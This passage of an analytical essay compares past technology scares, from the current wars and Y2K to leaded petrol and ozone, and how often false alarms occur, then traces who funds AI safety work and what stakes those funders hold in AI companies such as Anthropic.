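Nevertheless, the danger was real. At the same voltage, alternating current at the frequencies power companies use is more likely than direct current to send the heart into a fatal rhythm, and New York's badly insulated overhead wires did kill people. In October 1889, a lineman named John Feeks died in front of a crowd in a tangle of wires above a Manhattan street. The city could have dealt with much of this danger by making every company insulate and maintain its wires. But Edison wrote in the *North American Review* that November that he would like to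 prohibit alternating current entirely.

Edison's campaign against alternating current didn't stop Westinghouse from winning customers, and in 1892 Edison's company merged with a rival that made alternating-current equipment, forming General Electric. Edison's financial interest in the scare is well documented, but it is much less clear that he profited from it. The economic historian Paul David argued in *The Hero and the Herd in Technological History* (1991) that the campaign made commercial sense as a delaying tactic, which protected the value of Edison's holdings while he prepared to leave the business. That is a reasonable inference from what Edison did, but nobody can observe what his shares would have been worth without the campaign.

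### The Michelangelo virus

The Michelangelo virus lay hidden on personal computers until 6 March, the artist's birthday, and then overwrote part of the hard disk. Few people outside the computer industry had heard of it until January 1992, when manufacturers admitted shipping infected computers and software. Reporters then looked for experts who could predict the damage, many of whom sold antivirus software. John McAfee, the best known of them, gave a range that went up to five million infected computers, and reporters mostly repeated the highest figure.

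Shops ran short of antivirus programs. On the day itself, the virus destroyed data on perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 computers worldwide. The usual estimates are based on reports from victims and are probably too low.

Prevention must explain some of the gap between the prediction and the result, because people who bought the software found the virus and removed it, and others left their computers off or changed the date. But if five million computers had the virus and 20,000 lost data, owners must have protected 99.6% of them. That is hard to believe, because many people at the time had never run an antivirus program. Even if victims reported only a tenth of the losses, owners would have had to protect 96%.

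McAfee's company sold shares to the public that October, so the story appeals to people who think he invented the threat. Demand clearly rose sharply, but no reliable figure separates the sales caused by the scare from those a growing industry would have made anyway. Some protection was free; Symantec, for example, gave away a program that dealt with Michelangelo, though a giveaway can be good advertising for the full product. The virus was real, and people found many others while looking for it.

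### Cyberporn and filtering software

The cover of *Time* magazine on 3 July 1995 showed a horrified child at a keyboard and the word "CYBERPORN". The story relied on *Marketing Pornography on the Information Superhighway* (1995), a study by Martin Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. Rimm reported that pornography made up 83.5% of the images in the Usenet online discussion groups where people stored pictures.

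Many readers took this to mean that most of the internet was pornography, but *Time*'s own article stated that pornographic image files made up about 3% of Usenet messages, and that Usenet made up 11.5% of internet traffic. Together these figures imply about 0.3% of internet traffic, if messages are a fair guide to traffic. Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak, who studied online marketing at Vanderbilt University, pointed out that much of Rimm's material came from private adult bulletin boards, which charged for access and weren't on the open internet.

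*Time* had obtained early access to the study, which gave it an alarming and widely discussed cover story. Orben leaves out this kind of gain to the press, although nobody has published a figure for what the cover earned. Politicians gained as well. Senator Charles Grassley promoted Rimm's findings in the Senate. The scare began before the cover appeared. The Senate had voted 84 to 16 for a law against indecent material online almost three weeks before the cover date, and SurfWatch, one of the first filtering programs for home computers, had been on sale since May.

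The filter makers were unusual in that an effective ban would have reduced parents' need for their products. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the law's restrictions on indecent material, partly because parents could use filtering software instead. In December 2000 Congress required schools and libraries to install filters if they wanted certain federal subsidies for internet access. That requirement clearly created demand, but how much the sellers profited from it is a matter of inference.

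The filters did more or less what the sellers promised. Richardson and colleagues tested several products on thousands of web pages in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (2002). At their least restrictive settings, the filters blocked 87% of pornographic pages and 1.4% of health pages. The strictest settings blocked only four percentage points more of the pornography, 91%, but also blocked 24% of the health pages.

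Rimm's headline number was misleading, but the parents who worried that children would easily find pornography online turned out to be right.

### The year-2000 bug and the prevention problem

To save memory, many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year. When 1999 ended, such a program might read the new year as 1900 and calculate that a pensioner born in 1935 was minus 35 years old. People feared that banks, power stations and air traffic control would fail at the same moment.

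In November 1999 the US Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on Y2K repairs between 1995 and 2001, or $365 for every resident. The economist John Quiggin put Australia's bill at about A$12 billion in *The Y2K Scare* (2005). Consultancies and software contractors gained work, and some Indian firms used the bug to win their first large Western clients. But these totals overstate what vendors gained from the bug, because much of the money paid companies' own programmers, and some of it bought computers that the companies would soon have replaced anyway.

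Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Pentagon lost the ability to process data from some spy satellites for several hours. A less visible but more harmful failure occurred in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and therefore their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results before staff noticed the error in May.

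The two obvious explanations for the calm are that the repairs worked and that there was never much to repair. Suppose the bug would have caused chaos, but repairs had a 90% chance of preventing it. A quiet New Year was then 90% likely, compared with almost certain if the bug was trivial. These probabilities are so similar that the quiet is hardly evidence for either explanation over the other. This prevention problem makes people who fixed a real danger look like people who raised a false alarm.

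Systems that nobody repaired are much better evidence of how serious the Y2K bug was, because most of them should have failed if it was serious. Sceptics point out that Italy and Russia did far less than the United States and came through about as well. Only 28% of American schools reported in September 1999 that their essential systems were ready, and about 1.5 million small American businesses had reportedly done nothing. On the first working day of 2000, the US Small Business Administration received about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly the same as on a normal day. Quiggin concluded that much of the spending had been unnecessary.

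People who worked on the repairs find this unfair. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who dealt with the bug for the consultancy Deloitte, has argued that things stayed calm because engineers found and fixed serious faults. He had a professional interest in the work, but he also saw the faults. His side can fairly reply to the example of Italy that late starters could use software that IBM, Microsoft and others had already repaired at someone else's expense. Less computerised economies also had less to go wrong.

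The comparison with small businesses has a similar weakness. We can learn little from a shop with a cash register and a three-year-old computer about a bank whose payment system dated from the 1970s. Both sides could be largely right if the bug was dangerous in a limited number of old and important systems, where repairs were worth the money, and harmless almost everywhere else, where the money was mostly wasted.

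Managers had good reason to overspend even if no consultant misled them. A manager who skipped the repairs would be blamed for any failure, while one who paid for useless repairs could take credit if nothing went wrong. Lawyers were also preparing to sue companies that hadn't done enough. Reputational incentives can therefore lead to needless spending even when nobody exaggerates the danger to make a sale.

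### Anti-5G pendants

5G mobile networks use non-ionising radio waves, which don't damage DNA. According to Citi Newsroom, the World Health Organization considers the networks safe and not fundamentally different from 3G and 4G. Some people who believe otherwise have attacked transmitters, and others have bought jewellery sold as protection against 5G.

In 2021, the Dutch nuclear safety authority (ANVS) told owners of ten products to stop wearing them (*Do you have a ‘Quantum Pendant’ anti-5G pendant or a ‘negative ion’*). The products contained radioactive material and gave off ionising radiation, which can damage DNA. At least one group of customers had therefore received a small dose of harmful radiation from products they bought to protect themselves from harmless radiation. The authority ordered Dutch sellers to stop trading in the products immediately.

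Notebookcheck's headline, *Nuclear Safety authority discovers 5G-blocking bracelets, pendants and other products*, suggests that all the products were sold as 5G protection, but ANVS describes only the Quantum Pendant that way. The rest were wristbands, necklaces and a sleep mask whose sellers claimed that "negative ions" improve health.

*Radioactivity measurements in 'negative ion' consumer products* (Brandhoff, 2022) reports the laboratory results behind the ban. All ten products exceeded the Dutch limit for radioactive thorium of 1 becquerel per gram (one atomic decay per second in each gram). Brandhoff also calculated the yearly dose to the most exposed square centimetre of skin, cautiously assuming that people wore the jewellery day and night and the mask for eight hours a night.

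| Product | Yearly skin dose (millisieverts) |
|---|---|
| Dog tag | 50 |
| Sleep mask | 47 |
| Children's "Smiley" wristband | 34 |
| Quantum Pendant | 32 |
| Black-and-white necklace (lowest of the ten) | 13 |
| Average background exposure in the Netherlands | 2.6 |
| Legal limit for skin | 50 |

Actual doses could differ from these by several dozen percent. ANVS judged the health risk to be low, although it couldn't rule out harm from years of constant wear. Other regulators were less concerned. AGES's *Radioactivity in products and goods* reports that none of the products the Austrian agency had examined posed a health risk, and that the most radioactive pendant would give its wearer 0.06 millisieverts a year. That is probably a dose averaged over the whole body, so it doesn't contradict the much higher Dutch figures for a small patch of skin. ANVS told owners not to put their pendants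 in the household rubbish, but BfS, the German radiation protection office, says people can throw such pendants away with household rubbish. BfS also found no scientific evidence that they benefit anyone's health.

A pendant is a good example of a credence good, because the buyer can't tell by wearing it whether it works or whether it is radioactive. The Dutch investigation began because private citizens reported their suspicions, one of them citing videos by a YouTuber who had investigated such products.

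The earnings of the ten products' sellers are unknown, but sales at American Aires, a listed Canadian company, give some idea of the wider market. American Aires sells devices that it says transform electromagnetic fields to support health, though none of the ten products came from it. In *Aires Announces Record Q2 2025 Revenue of 6.0 Million* (2025), the company reported sales of C$6.0 million for the quarter, up from C$2.8 million a year earlier, and attributed the growth largely to bigger advertising and marketing budgets. It reported C$7.39 million for the next quarter (American Aires, 2025).

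Neither set of figures is audited. The announcement of record third-quarter sales also describes efforts to preserve cash and secure enough money to keep operating, which suggests that selling to worried people isn't always very profitable. If the company has to advertise heavily to find each customer, much of the money may be going to the businesses that sell it ads.

### Leaded petrol, where reassurance paid

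In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the additive. That October, five workers at a Standard Oil refinery died after breathing lead fumes, several of them in violent delirium.

At a conference the Surgeon General held in May 1925, an industry executive called the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead a "gift of God". An expert committee reported in 1926 that it had no good grounds for banning the additive but that the government should keep studying its safety. The government largely left that research to industry. *A "Gift of God"?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes the controversy.

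For the next four decades, the leading authority on lead in petrol was Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, whose laboratory at the University of Cincinnati relied on industry money. Kehoe held that lead in the body was natural and that anyone who thought ordinary exposure was harmful should prove it. Since his laboratory did much of the research, critics had little evidence of harm to cite. Tobacco companies later funded doubt about health risks on a larger scale. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had needed lead-free samples to measure the age of the Earth, argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead.

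The United States began phasing lead out of petrol in the 1970s. Pirkle and colleagues reported in *The Decline in Blood Lead Levels in the United States* (1994) that average blood lead fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre. Manufacturers were also removing lead from food cans, so the petrol phase-out doesn't explain all of the fall. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (2022) that lead from petrol had lowered Americans' IQ by a total of 824 million points. That estimate comes from a model and could be well off, but the harm would be small only if the estimate were too high by an enormous factor.

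Ethyl's owners sold the company for $200 million in 1962. It is unclear exactly how much of that value depended on Kehoe's reassurances, but a ban in 1926 would have destroyed most of it. A few people also stood to gain from alarm. Alcohol also prevents engine knock, so its producers would have welcomed a ban. Dismissing the warnings for that reason would have been a serious mistake.

Orben thinks technology companies now benefit from slow science in much the same way. According to a University of Cambridge summary of their later paper in *Science*, she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell argue that these companies leave safety research to poorly funded outsiders, obstruct their access to data, and then cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to regulate. Matias compares the companies to the oil and chemical industries. The later paper usefully corrects the first, which could give readers the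 impression that slow research mainly prolongs needless worry.

### Ozone depletion, where the warning was right and still paid

Midgley also led the team that developed CFCs as refrigerants, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would rise into the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, called the theory unproven and promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they were dangerous. British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985.

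DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs in 1986, a year before governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which eventually phased the chemicals out. Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the company had commercial reasons. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profit margins, and DuPont was well placed to sell substitutes at higher prices. Customers wouldn't switch to the substitutes while CFCs were legal, but a treaty would make them. DuPont's change of position and its work on substitutes are documented, but its motive is inferred, since the scientific evidence was also getting stronger.

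The company therefore stood to gain from reassuring the public while its main product was CFCs, and from regulation once it had something else to sell, although ultraviolet light was equally dangerous in both periods.

The prevention problem is much less severe for ozone depletion than for the year-2000 bug, because scientists measured the damage before anyone repaired it. They also found the chlorine that was destroying the ozone, and later saw chlorine levels decline as CFC production stopped. Newman and colleagues used a computer model in *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (2009) to estimate that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been lost by 2065 without regulation. A 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations projected that the ozone layer would recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066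 over Antarctica.

### Why past scares give no base rate

Lists of old technology scares that came to nothing are weak evidence that current fears about AI are unfounded, because the people who compile them usually leave out warnings that proved right, such as those about leaded petrol. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* notes that cameras, drones and wearable devices all went through "privacy panic cycles" before people accepted them, and suggests that some ethical concerns about AI may fade in the same way. Some of them may, but a list of scares that faded can't show how often that happens.

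Some definitions of a scare exclude warnings that prove correct. *Health Scares*, a review of research on the subject, for example, distinguishes health scares by the gap between perceived and actual risk. Even so, its examples include SARS, which killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003.

Researchers' counts of false alarms vary widely. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, collected 88 cases in which someone claimed that a government had regulated a risk that didn't exist. They judged only four to be false alarms: the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, a warning label on saccharin, resistance to food irradiation, and measures against a corn disease. About a third of the other cases were real dangers, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled.

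Hansen and Tickner count a scare as a false alarm only if a government acted on it and scientists later became highly confident that the danger wasn't there. The scare about the MMR vaccine and autism therefore doesn't count, because no government stopped the vaccinations, although the fear was unfounded and many parents refused the vaccine. Mobile phones don't count either, because Hansen and Tickner considered the long-term evidence incomplete. A critical article carried by Cambridge Network objects to this definition. The objection is a strong one when the question is who gains from alarm, because a firm can sell many pendants without any government acting.

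The sociologist Allan Mazur used later science to judge 31 public controversies about health and technology between 1948 and 1971, taken from Edward Lawless's 1977 book. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book from the institute that published it, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. That makes 42% of them false, compared with under 5% of Hansen and Tickner's cases.

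Mazur's method is the better of the two for this purpose, because Lawless chose the cases before the outcomes of many of them were known. But Lawless chose famous controversies, so his list leaves out warnings that nobody noticed and those that everyone accepted without a fight. With only 31 cases, the true share of false warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to about 60%, even if the cases were a random sample of all warnings, which they aren't.

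Mazur also found that warnings were more often true when they began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from government agents or citizens' groups. Warnings were no more or less likely to be valid when sources or journalists had made unusual efforts to get coverage. If that result holds more widely, a publicity campaign may be good evidence that somebody wants attention, but it is poor evidence against the danger being publicised.

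A count of false alarms doesn't show how many of them were mistakes. In 1976 the US government set aside $135 million for vaccines against a swine flu that never spread. Earlier flu pandemics, in 1957 and 1968, had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccines could have prevented a loss of $3.9 billion, they were worth buying if the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5%, not counting the harm the vaccinations did to some people. A government that followed this rule would be right to raise alarms even though most of them would be false.

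## Funding records: who pays for AI safety and what they own

The money behind AI safety is easier to trace than the profits from most older technology scares because the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, publishes yearly totals and many of its grants. Coefficient, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mostly gives away the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

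Part of the increase comes from a few very large grants. Coefficient approved $160 million, its biggest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Coefficient also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute, 12 days after first talking to him. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it.

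### The other sources of money

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who want to apply for grants or make them, lists the main funders with rough figures.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Mostly wealthy donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
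| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss non-profit that also invests in companies | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |

Including several smaller funds, the list totals about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Some of these figures are guesses. The Longview forecast, for example, comes from doubling six months' growth in a total on Longview's website. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130 million in grants when the digest estimated $250 million for the year. Some money appears twice because one fund often gives to another. The totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

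Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was one of the field's first big donors but is now a fairly small one. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports about $34 million for 89 organisations in his fund's 2025 round, 86% of it for AI.

The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, endowed it with cryptocurrency worth $665 million on paper. Selling that much of a thinly traded coin pushes its price down, and a commenter on *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* guessed that the institute could get about $300 million for it. The institute has given little of this to other groups. The post itself estimates that the institute made $5 million in grants in 2024.

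Governments pay for some of the work too. In 2023, Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. That was more than philanthropists gave to AI safety that year, although the money was for more than one year. The US National Science Foundation planned $20 million of safety research grants for 2023 and 2024, but a quarter of that came from Open Philanthropy. In the interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, says that governments have struggled to keep staff and that philanthropy can build expertise for regulators to hire later.

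### Why the totals disagree

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of the AI safety movement, maps the groups that warn about AI and their funders. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 she traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Her October 2026 map totals $2.879 billion.

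The new map adds up past grants, transfers between groups, recommendations and projections, which can count the same money several times. If a foundation gives $10 million to a fund, and the fund passes $6 million of it to a research group, adding the two payments gives $16 million, although the foundation gave only $10 million. Counting an adviser's recommendation of the original grant raises the total to $26 million, and counting a projected $10 million renewal next year raises it to $36 million.

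Her total may still be about the right size. Coefficient's figures for 2024 to 2026 add up to more than $1.5 billion if it meets its forecast, and people inside the field have counted about $2.8 billion since 2003, partly using rough estimates. Her two totals differ by about $1.9 billion, which is also close to the forecast for 2026 in the digest of funders. That could be a coincidence, but it suggests much of the growth in her count reflects real or expected giving this year.

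The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, gives a much larger figure. Its report *The $43 Billion Machine* claims that a network of effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic has already "deployed" $5.9 billion. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* describes that sum as six years of grants, lobbying, political causes and dark money. In the press release *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, Buzzetti rounds it up to $6 billion and says the groups spent it "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes".

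Coefficient's grants for all causes make up $3.9 billion of the $5.9 billion, or about two-thirds, and most of that money had nothing to do with AI. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that Open Philanthropy gave roughly $336 million to AI safety up to 2023, out of $2.8 billion in total grants. Adding Coefficient's figures for 2024 and 2025 brings the AI safety total to about $855 million, less than a quarter of the $3.9 billion. Even if the post missed half of the AI grants up to 2023, the share would be only about 30%.

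According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving has gone to global health, including work on malaria, clean water and vitamin A deficiency. Coefficient Giving recently raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell, which recommends health charities, from $175 million to $1 billion. Buzzetti's method would count much of this giving as spending on left-wing causes.

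The difference was lost as people repeated the figure. The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article that presents the $5.9 billion as evidence that "doomers have been spending a fortune". A reader would naturally assume that the money was spent on warnings about AI.

Nobody has spent the rest of the $43 billion yet. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the promise at $5.4 billion per founder in early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Seven times $5.4 billion is $37.8 billion, the exact sum that the Bull Moose Project lists as publicly committed. After Anthropic's flotation in November, the same promise was worth $112 billion. That increase would raise the $43 billion total to nearly $118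 billion without any new gifts.

Despite their faults, maps of this kind are good evidence that AI safety funding is concentrated and that organisations depend on large funders. Coefficient alone accounts for more than half of the 2026 funding projected in the digest, and Berger told Smith that Redwood Research clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropic support. If Coefficient stopped funding AI safety, many organisations would shrink or close.

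A map of grants can't show that a grant changed anyone's view. Suppose 80 of the 100 groups that want strict AI laws receive money from Coefficient. The grants may have persuaded them, or Coefficient may have looked for groups that already wanted strict laws. The map would look the same either way. To tell which happened, we would need a record of what each group said before its first grant, preferably compared with similar groups whose applications failed.

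### Whether the money came before the alarm

If donors manufactured public concern about AI, their funding should have come before the concern. The two are hard to compare over time because nobody has counted grants in the same way for long. But the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has used the same question since 2021 to ask whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited.

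| Year | AI safety grants | What the figure covers | Americans more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | Estimated total spending | – |
| 2019 | $40 million | Effective altruist sources | – |
| 2021 | – | – | 37% |
| 2022 | $32 million | FTX's charitable fund only, to August | 38% |
| 2023 | $80 million | Open Philanthropy and two other funds | 52% |
| 2024 | $111 million to $216 million | Nine sources | 51% |
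| 2025 | $550 million | The digest's list of funders | 50% |
| 2026 | $1.8 billion (expected) | The digest's list of funders | – |

Estimates for 2024 vary widely, largely because they define AI safety funding differently. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists only $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy that year, while Coefficient now reports $168 million. The post covers only research on risks from very advanced AI, whereas Coefficient also counts security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). Some of the apparent jump in 2025 therefore comes from broader counting, though Coefficient's own, more consistent figures also roughly doubled that year.

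Some AI safety funding clearly came before the public alarm about AI. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) dates the organization's first AI safety funding to 2015, seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That timing is consistent both with donors paying to create the alarm and with donors noticing a real danger early. Grants made after a scare would be just as ambiguous, since they might go to groups profiting from it or be a sensible response to new evidence.

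Public concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, when grants were still small and tens of millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. Grants then grew several times over by 2025, but the share of the population that was concerned stayed at about half. If grants raised public concern at a roughly steady rate, concern should have kept rising.

This is evidence against the idea that money drives general unease about AI, but it isn't conclusive. The Future of Life Institute already had Buterin's gift when it published its letter in March 2023, and a modest sum can pay for a widely covered letter. Later grants may have kept concern from fading. Many of them also paid for technical research or for work with officials, who have more influence over laws than the average Pew respondent. The Pew question is about AI in daily life, so an answer may reflect worries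 about jobs or privacy rather than extinction.

Attention to AI rose again in the autumn of 2026. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the AI blogger Zvi quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week as in the previous year. Shor also found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Still, AI ranked 22nd out of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. Zvi, who is very worried about AI, doubts that all of the shift in opinion will last once people think about the issue more.

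The attack on Hugging Face in July and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September explain a change that happens within a week much better than grants do. But money can prepare a group to use such events. Nate Soares of MIRI, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, arranged a meeting with one member of Congress and found at least six there.

The largest grants came at about the same time as this attention, and partly before it. Coefficient's August total followed the July attack, but Coefficient was probably considering many of those grants earlier. Its stated reasons are faster AI progress, AI companies' growing revenue and the new donors it expects soon. The last two connect the grant budget to the companies' success.

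### What the funders own

According to Forbes India, Moskovitz and Tuna gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Tuna said this was "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money". Neither the couple nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI. In early 2025 they moved their Anthropic shares, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a non-profit. Tuna said this would send any large return to charity and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

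In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that stories of AI doom raise the value of Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, and that those shares help pay for METR, the evaluator that examines Anthropic's models. Protos didn't check the claims in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, but it reported that Forbes had put the stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic. Moskovitz replied that the shares bring "no personal benefit", and Berger replied that they hadn't gone to Coefficient. METR says it refuses money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models for testing.

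Both replies can be true. The transfer removes the couple's private profit, but the non-profit that received the shares has more to give away when Anthropic's share price rises. How much more is uncertain. If the $500 million estimate used Anthropic's September 2025 valuation of $183 billion, the stake was about 0.27% of the company. At Anthropic's stock-market valuation of $1.5 trillion, that stake would be worth about $4 billion, ignoring any dilution by new shares, while a stake at the upper limit of 0.8% would be worth $12 billion. The couple had about $21 billion elsewhere in late 2025, so Anthropic shares could now make up between a sixth and a third of what they have left to give, compared with about 2% a year earlier.

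Tallinn has a similar interest. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, notes that he led the same 2021 funding round and attends Anthropic's board meetings as an observer. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its projects, including the rating method. The article compares this to a drug company's early investor funding the institute that evaluates the drug.

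Tallinn's giving doesn't look like an attempt to protect his investment, though. SaferAI has downgraded Anthropic three times. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI, veto committees and off-switches, all of which could cost Anthropic's shareholders a lot. The article objects that such an arrangement needs disclosure whatever the ratings are. That is reasonable, but disclosure rules exist to help people judge whether money has biased a result, and the results here suggest it hasn't.

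The personal ties are just as close. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, also found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Berger, however, told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

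### The Anthropic listing

An Associated Press article on KSL values the founders' pledge at $112 billion, based on Anthropic's initial public offering price. The pledge isn't legally binding, and much of the money may go to other causes. But if the founders gave away a tenth of it each year, and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.1 billion a year, about as much as Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

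Anthropic's 5,300 employees are another potential source of funding. When they donate shares to a charity, the company matches the gift with shares of its own, so the charity ends up with more Anthropic stock. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation, into a new Public Benefit Fund. In reply to a critic, Amodei listed this among the things the company has done for the public good, and Zvi accepts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that those things were expensive. Giving up 5% of a company is a large sacrifice for its other shareholders, but it would be a stronger signal if an independent body controlled the shares. A company that owns the fund can choose its beneficiaries and take credit for the gifts, and an evaluator that hopes for a grant may hesitate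 to criticise the company.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that leading AI companies, including OpenAI, could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. Only part of this money would go to AI safety, and the total depends on share prices staying high.

### How a grant budget moves with share prices

Suppose two foundations each have $15 billion and give away 10% of it every year. The first holds $5 billion in AI shares and $10 billion in other investments. The second holds only AI shares.

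| | Grants at today's price | If AI shares fall by 80% | If AI shares double |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third in AI shares | $1.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2 billion |
| All in AI shares | $1.5 billion | $300 million | $3 billion |

Suppose an advocacy group asks for $10 million to campaign for a law that would slow AI, and the campaign would raise the law's chance of passing by one percentage point. If the law cut AI share prices by 20%, the second foundation would lose $3 billion. A one-point increase in the chance of that loss would cost it $30 million on average, three times the grant. For the first foundation, the average loss would be $10 million. A foundation with no AI shares would pay only the grant.

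Rules that protect established companies have the opposite effect. If compulsory audits cost the leading AI companies 2% of their value but kept out new rivals that would have cost them 5%, their shares would be worth about 3% more with the audits than without them. The second foundation would then be $450 million richer. A funder in this position can sincerely support AI safety and still have a financial reason to prefer audits to a slowdown.

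These numbers are invented, and several things weaken the incentive in practice. Grantmakers don't receive a share of the endowment, and someone who thinks AI might kill everyone should be willing to give up $3 billion to prevent it. A slowdown would also give safety researchers more time, so each remaining dollar might achieve more. A safety funder can even have a good reason to hold AI shares, because they tend to rise when AI advances quickly and the need for money is most urgent. An investor who bought them only for that reason would own the same portfolio as one who bought them for profit.

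Selection can have a similar effect even if no grantmaker thinks about share prices. If people who own AI shares become the biggest donors, those who think companies like Anthropic can make AI safe will have more to give than those who refused to invest in them or work for them.

### What grantmakers worry about

Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. His company FTX went bankrupt that November, wiping out his fortune, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money. Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity, told Transformer that gifts from Anthropic's employees wouldn't carry the risk of having to be returned, because the employees earned their shares legitimately. A fall in the share price would stop future gifts but wouldn't oblige charities to pay back old ones.

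Austin Chen, the founder of the grantmaking platform Manifund, asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are "pretty leveraged into AI". One commenter cited an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's Claude and thought the chance was higher, if anything. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled.

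That last argument works less well for independent scrutiny of existing systems than for research on future ones. A company whose shares have collapsed might cut its safety staff and rush out products just as evaluators run short of money. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) calls independent scrutiny "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That is an overstatement today, since Moskovitz's Facebook money still pays for much of this scrutiny, but it could become accurate if Anthropic's founders and staff become the main donors.

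The most serious worry is that some groups won't get money. Transformer quotes an effective altruist who predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". The publication expects little Anthropic wealth to reach groups such as PauseAI or MIRI, which want to stop the development of more powerful AI. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, and critics regard his argument as motivated reasoning. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

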